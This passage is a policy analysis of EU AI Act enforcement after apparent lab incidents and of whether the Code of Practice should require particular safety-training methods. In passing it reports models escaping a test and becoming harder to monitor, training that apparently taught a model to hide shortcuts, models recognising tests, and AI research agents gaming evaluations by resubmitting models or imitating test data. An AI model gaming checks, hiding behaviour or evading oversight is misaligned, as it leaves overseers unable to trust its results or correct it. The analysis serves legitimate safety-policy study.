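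The Commission's later questions were more closely related to safety training. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission had asked both companies how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices after the incidents. It had also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, a problem OpenAI acknowledged when it released GPT-6 Astra. The answers could show whether the companies responded by retraining their agents, containing them better, or both.

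The Commission may open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing investigations of both companies, which could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information", which fall under Article 91, and was still assessing the answers.

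In an investigation, the Commission would first have to establish that the Act applies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The companies could rely on the Act's research exemption. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. A ruling on this point would affect how much freedom companies have with agents they use only internally.

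Some critics want the Commission to move faster. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to make sure the Commission uses its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also asked for more capacity to verify what companies report, because the most demanding duties depend on the providers' own declarations.

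### Narrowing the choice without a new law

The Commission could also limit the discretion of all signatories at once instead of challenging one company at a time. It has four main ways to do so without asking legislators to amend the Act.

| Route | Whom it would affect | State of play |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office guidance | Signatories, who have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with it | The Commission published a report on Commitment 8 in October 2026 |
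| Revised Code | Companies that sign the new version | The Commission plans a review at least every two years, so the first is due by mid-2027 |
| Harmonised standard | Companies that choose to follow it | The Commission had not requested one when the Code took effect |
| Common rules | All providers the rules cover | Not available while the Commission considers the Code adequate |

The Commission's quickest way to challenge a signatory's choice is to issue guidance. Its report on Commitment 8, which covers responsibility for managing risk, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries to set priorities for each Measure, and includes a detailed checklist for one of them. In a similar document on Commitment 5, the Commission could say that a company should test whether a model's refusals survive further training before publishing the model's parameters. The guidance would not bind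 courts, but a signatory that ignored it would need a good explanation.

A revised Code could make a training method compulsory, but only for companies that sign it. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 56* tasks the AI Office with encouraging revisions, particularly as new standards emerge. If the Office asked for too much, companies could refuse to sign and show compliance in another way.

Like the Code, a harmonised standard would be voluntary, but complying with it would give companies a presumption of conformity, which the Code does not. It could replace the Code as the main reference, because companies may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance only until a standard is published. If the standard specified data filtering for certain models, a company could still use another method but would have to prove that it was sufficient.

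Only common rules could bind companies without their agreement. The Commission would adopt these rules in an implementing act, through a procedure involving a committee of member states. Article 56 allows this if a code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds it inadequate. The deadline seems to apply only to an unfinished code, so the Commission could still adopt common rules if the AI Office later found the Code inadequate. The rules could only specify how to carry out the Act's existing duties and would have to be proportionate, so they probably couldn't require every provider to filter its training data.

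Since the amendment of July 2026, the Commission itself assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion. It would have to reverse its approval of the Code before it could replace the Code with its own rules.

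## Whether the Code should require particular training methods

The first review of the Code is due by mid-2027, and a revised version could turn one of the examples in Measure 5.1 into a duty. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) came close to asking for this during the drafting, when it wanted firm requirements where the second draft encouraged signatories to consider six kinds of mitigation. Microsoft and Anthropic have argued for flexibility. Both positions rest partly on factual claims about training, such as how much it costs and how quickly the methods change. Two studies from August 2026 are relevant to several of these claims.

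### Cost and competition

One argument for a requirement is that safety training costs money and can make a model less useful, so a company that fears losing customers has a reason to do less of it. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 experts on 27 ways to reduce systemic risk. Several doubted that a company under competitive pressure would halt development after crossing a danger threshold. If every signatory had to use the same training method, none could gain an advantage by leaving it out. But the duty would not bind companies that had not signed the Code, and a signatory that found it too expensive could withdraw.

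The cost also depends on the method. Data filtering requires training a new model, whereas training a finished model to behave better can be cheap. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten measurable failures, including deception, power-seeking and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, each costing about $4 an hour to run. They proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes on one processor, looked at the scores and tried again. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen.

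In a smaller trial on a commercial model, an agent created training data for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already received some training of this kind, and the audit covered only the ten failures. Still, the result weakens the claim that companies will skimp on safety training because it is expensive.

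The claim that safety training can reduce usefulness is better supported. The study also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers on seven of the ten failures. For three of the seven, none of their ideas both improved the model on every safety test and passed the check on general ability. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea but could not test and revise it. A company short of time might face the same problem and prefer to skip the training.

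### Which methods are established enough to name

Supporters of a requirement also have to show that some methods are reliable enough to write into a rule. At least 91% of the experts in the 2024 survey considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. Uuk and colleagues selected eight priority measures, based on how effective the experts thought each measure was and how often they included it in their preferred combination. But none of the eight was a training method. The list included outside audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Only input and output filtering closely matches one of the Code's examples.

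The experts' comments help to explain this. Many thought training a model to be harmless helped with bias and offensive language, but several pointed out that determined users could get around it. Several saw benefits in filtering training data to reduce chemical and biological risks, while others expected models to work out the missing knowledge from harmless text. One thought filtering would work better for models built in the following two years than for later ones. Those two years have passed, and researchers have still published little about how well filtering works on the largest models.

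The survey's respondents gave their opinions before the Code existed and before O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtering could withstand a good deal of further training. Only 8% of them worked in industry. Uuk and colleagues also told them to imagine ideal conditions, in which the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a capable regulator supervised them. The answers therefore can't show whether a requirement would work in practice.

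Neither refusal training nor data filtering is an obvious candidate for a rule that applies to every signatory. Every large developer knows how to do refusal training, but it protects poorly against skilled attackers. Data filtering may protect better against them, but its value for the largest models is less certain.

### Whether a named duty is easier to check

Measure 5.1 requires "appropriate" mitigations, and a company and the AI Office can argue for a long time about what that means. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes similar complaints about the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Critics say the Act's open-ended list of systemic risks leaves interpretation to political pressure and negotiation with the platforms. CAIDP objects to permissive wording in the Code for a similar reason.

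If the Code required companies to train their models to refuse dangerous requests, an official could quickly check whether a company had done so. However, a company could truthfully report this training after fine-tuning its model on a few hundred crude examples. Officials would still need to test whether the refusals withstand attack, which takes much longer. If the Code instead required "sufficiently robust" refusal training, the AI Office would still have to judge robustness, as it does now.

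Requiring particular training methods would make it easier to see when a company had not used one, since a Model Report need not mention methods that the company rejected. But the Code could solve that problem just by requiring companies to explain why they did not use a method.

### Whether loss of control is a special case

A company can often replace refusal training with filters or access limits when the danger is misuse, but it has fewer alternatives when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. OpenAI took this view when it released GPT-6 Astra and described alignment as its main protection against misbehaviour in a large public release. Loss of control is also a systemic risk that nobody can yet assess fully with the available data. Samwald and colleagues give the precautionary principle an important role in recital (g) of the chapter, particularly for such risks.

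This is a good argument for requiring some training against loss of control, but not for requiring a particular method. Alignment is a result developers hope to get from training, and the evidence is mixed on which methods produce it outside tests. Chen and colleagues reduced deception and power-seeking in their tests but did not check whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a normal part of building a commercial model. They also point out that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one, so an agent that uses test scores to improve its methods can't work on them.

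A general duty to train models to behave well would change little, since developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic already do so. Requiring one particular method would change more, but it could commit every signatory to a method that fails in high-stakes situations.

### How quickly methods change

Opponents of a requirement expect it to go out of date. When Anthropic announced in 2025 that it would sign the Code, it argued that the best policies are flexible and change with the technology. It had revised its Responsible Scaling Policy several times in nearly two years, and it said the industry was still developing best practices for assessing systemic risks.

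The revision that Anthropic described clarified which attackers one of its security standards covers, and the remark about best practices was about assessment, so neither example is about training. Anthropic also has an interest in remaining free to choose its own methods.

The experiment with AI agents provides more direct evidence. On all seven failures for which humans had proposed methods, the agents found a better one, after 6.4 hours on average. If the drafters had written the best human method into the Code, it would have been outdated within a day. However, the comparison favors the agents because they could learn from each attempt, which the humans could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so part of their lead is probably luck.

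Although improvements came within hours, the agents also relied heavily on general types of training that had been in use for three years. For power-seeking, 95% of their methods used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and most of these used a version published in 2023. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, 98% of the methods trained the model on better answers that it had written itself, an approach that also builds on work from 2023.

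A Code reviewed every two years could therefore name a broad type of training without going out of date, as Measure 5.1 does in its examples, but it could not sensibly prescribe the data or settings. Even a broad type might be too narrow for a general duty, because the agents settled on different types for different failures. Against jailbreaks, for instance, they combined safety fine-tuning with a direct edit to the part of the model's internal processing that controls refusal.

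### Empty compliance and harmful training

A company could also follow a requirement in form only. Some experts in the 2024 survey feared that risk thresholds and written safety arguments would become box-ticking exercises, and Hacker and colleagues report that the AI Act's duties on systemic risk have been similarly criticised as "risk theatre". Neither criticism was about training, but both could apply to it.

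Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, an agent built training data that imitated the test. The researchers caught and excluded these attempts, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. A company that lets AI agents design its safety training could therefore comply with the Code in form only, without anyone there intending it.

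Some training does harm. Google's accidental penalty, for example, seems to have taught a model to hide its shortcuts, and training against one failure can worsen another. In the trial on Claude Opus 4.8, the researchers therefore rejected any training data that significantly worsened one of the ten failures, made the model more aware of being tested, or made it more likely to refuse harmless requests. A fixed duty to use a method would not allow such decisions. The drafters could add an exception for cases where the method would increase the risk, but then each company would again decide for itself whether to use it.

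### Judging results instead of methods

If a model is safe, it seems not to matter how the company made it safe. Several experts in the survey took this view of unlearning and recommended evaluating outcomes rather than specific techniques. In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the Code during its drafting, makes the related proposal that future rules specify how much risk is acceptable, though he accepts that regulators would find it hard to set thresholds for every risk today. His example is aviation, where the US regulator limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours.

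A limit on how often a model may fail is useful only if someone can measure whether a company meets it. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a billion uses, a company would need about three billion independent tests without a failure. Deception is even harder to measure, because a model may recognise that it is being tested.

The argument for regulating results rather than training methods is weakest for loss of control, because nobody can measure the result. But without that measurement, researchers also can't tell which method works, so the AI Office would have little basis for choosing one to require.

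### Whether regulators can judge training research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examines how well people and AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone did not help, and overall agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements in which a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion.

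From these confident judgements, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs in which one proposal scored at least two points higher on a five-point scale. They estimate that experts would agree with the reference answer for 77% of these pairs, while the best AI model agreed for 60%. Because these are fairly clear cases, experts would probably do worse on a typical choice between two research ideas.

These figures are a reason not to ask officials to pick the most promising training method in advance. They are weaker evidence about whether the AI Office can judge a method that a company has already used. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *TASTE* also appeared, doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. The AI Office can take months, and it has the company's test results and sometimes access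 to the model.

The same disagreement among experts about which approach is better also makes the present rule hard to enforce, because the AI Office will struggle to prove that a company's choice was inappropriate. The study therefore supports rules based on test results more than it supports leaving companies to choose freely.

The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs doubted that the Commission had enough capacity. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also wanted a separate team to follow frontier AI developments, because no one was assigned to do so at the time. Without such a team, the Commission would find it hard to keep a list of required methods up to date.

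### Explaining why a method is missing

The Code already uses three kinds of rule that are more binding than a list of examples but less binding than a fixed duty. The table shows how each would apply to a signatory that does not want to filter its training data.

| Rule | Where the Code has something similar | What the signatory would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Use the method or explain its absence | External evaluation | Tell the AI Office why it did not filter |
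| Use the method or an equivalent | Security mitigations | Show that another measure achieves the same objective |
| Reach a minimum test result | Lighter duties for models no riskier than a reference model | Pass the test by any method |

The rule on external evaluation in Appendix 3.5 is stricter than a duty to explain. Signatories must use independent evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to a reference model or they can't find anyone qualified despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. A signatory that uses no outside evaluator must justify this in its Model Report. If it couldn't find one, it must also account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

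A similar rule for training would require a signatory to give a reason for each listed method it left out. This would mean a few more pages in the Model Report and perhaps a wider safety margin. Companies could give stock reasons, for example that filtering would be "disproportionate". But the AI Office could compare their answers, and a company that had never considered filtering would have to do so before pretraining to give a credible one.

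### Allowing an equivalent

For security, the Code sets an objective and a default method, and lets signatories use an equivalent instead. Applying this design to training would go further. Today a signatory has to show that its mitigations as a whole make the risk acceptable. Under this design, a signatory that used a substitute for data filtering would also have to show that the substitute achieves a particular objective.

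How much choice signatories kept would depend on how the objective was worded. Access limits would not be an equivalent if the objective were to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, because the knowledge would still be there. If it were to keep that knowledge from untrained attackers, a company that hosts its model could restrict access instead, but one that publishes its model's parameters could not, and in practice might have to filter its training data.

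A data filter may work poorly, which makes it a less dependable default than encryption is for security. In Anthropic's experiment, filtering removed only about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The Code would therefore need a standard for the default method as well as for any substitute, or a company could install a weak filter and consider the objective met. The design would work least well for deception, because nobody yet knows how to show that either the default or the substitute achieves the objective.

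### Setting minimum test results

If the Code set minimum test results, a signatory could choose any training method but would have less freedom to decide what counts as acceptable. A model that failed could not go on the market, even if the signatory's own criteria allowed it.

When the AI agents in the experiment trained against a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. A single public test would risk the same result, so the AI Office would need several tests and should keep at least one secret. It would also have to check general ability, because otherwise a company could pass by making its model refuse almost everything.

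How the scores are combined also matters. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how far training had closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They then took the geometric mean of the *n* results, which is the *n*th root of their product. If training closes 80% of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is zero. A company therefore couldn't make up for a complete failure on one test with good results on the others.

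However, a very unsafe model could do well on this measure by improving a lot and still be dangerous. The AI Office would need an absolute limit instead, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed, and would have to set it separately for each risk. It would also have to replace the tests as models became more capable.

Requiring minimum results would suit refusals and dangerous knowledge, which testers can measure reasonably well. For deception and power-seeking, a duty to explain is the better choice for now. It would give the AI Office more information without certifying a model that may have passed only because it recognised the test, or forcing every company to use the same unproven method.
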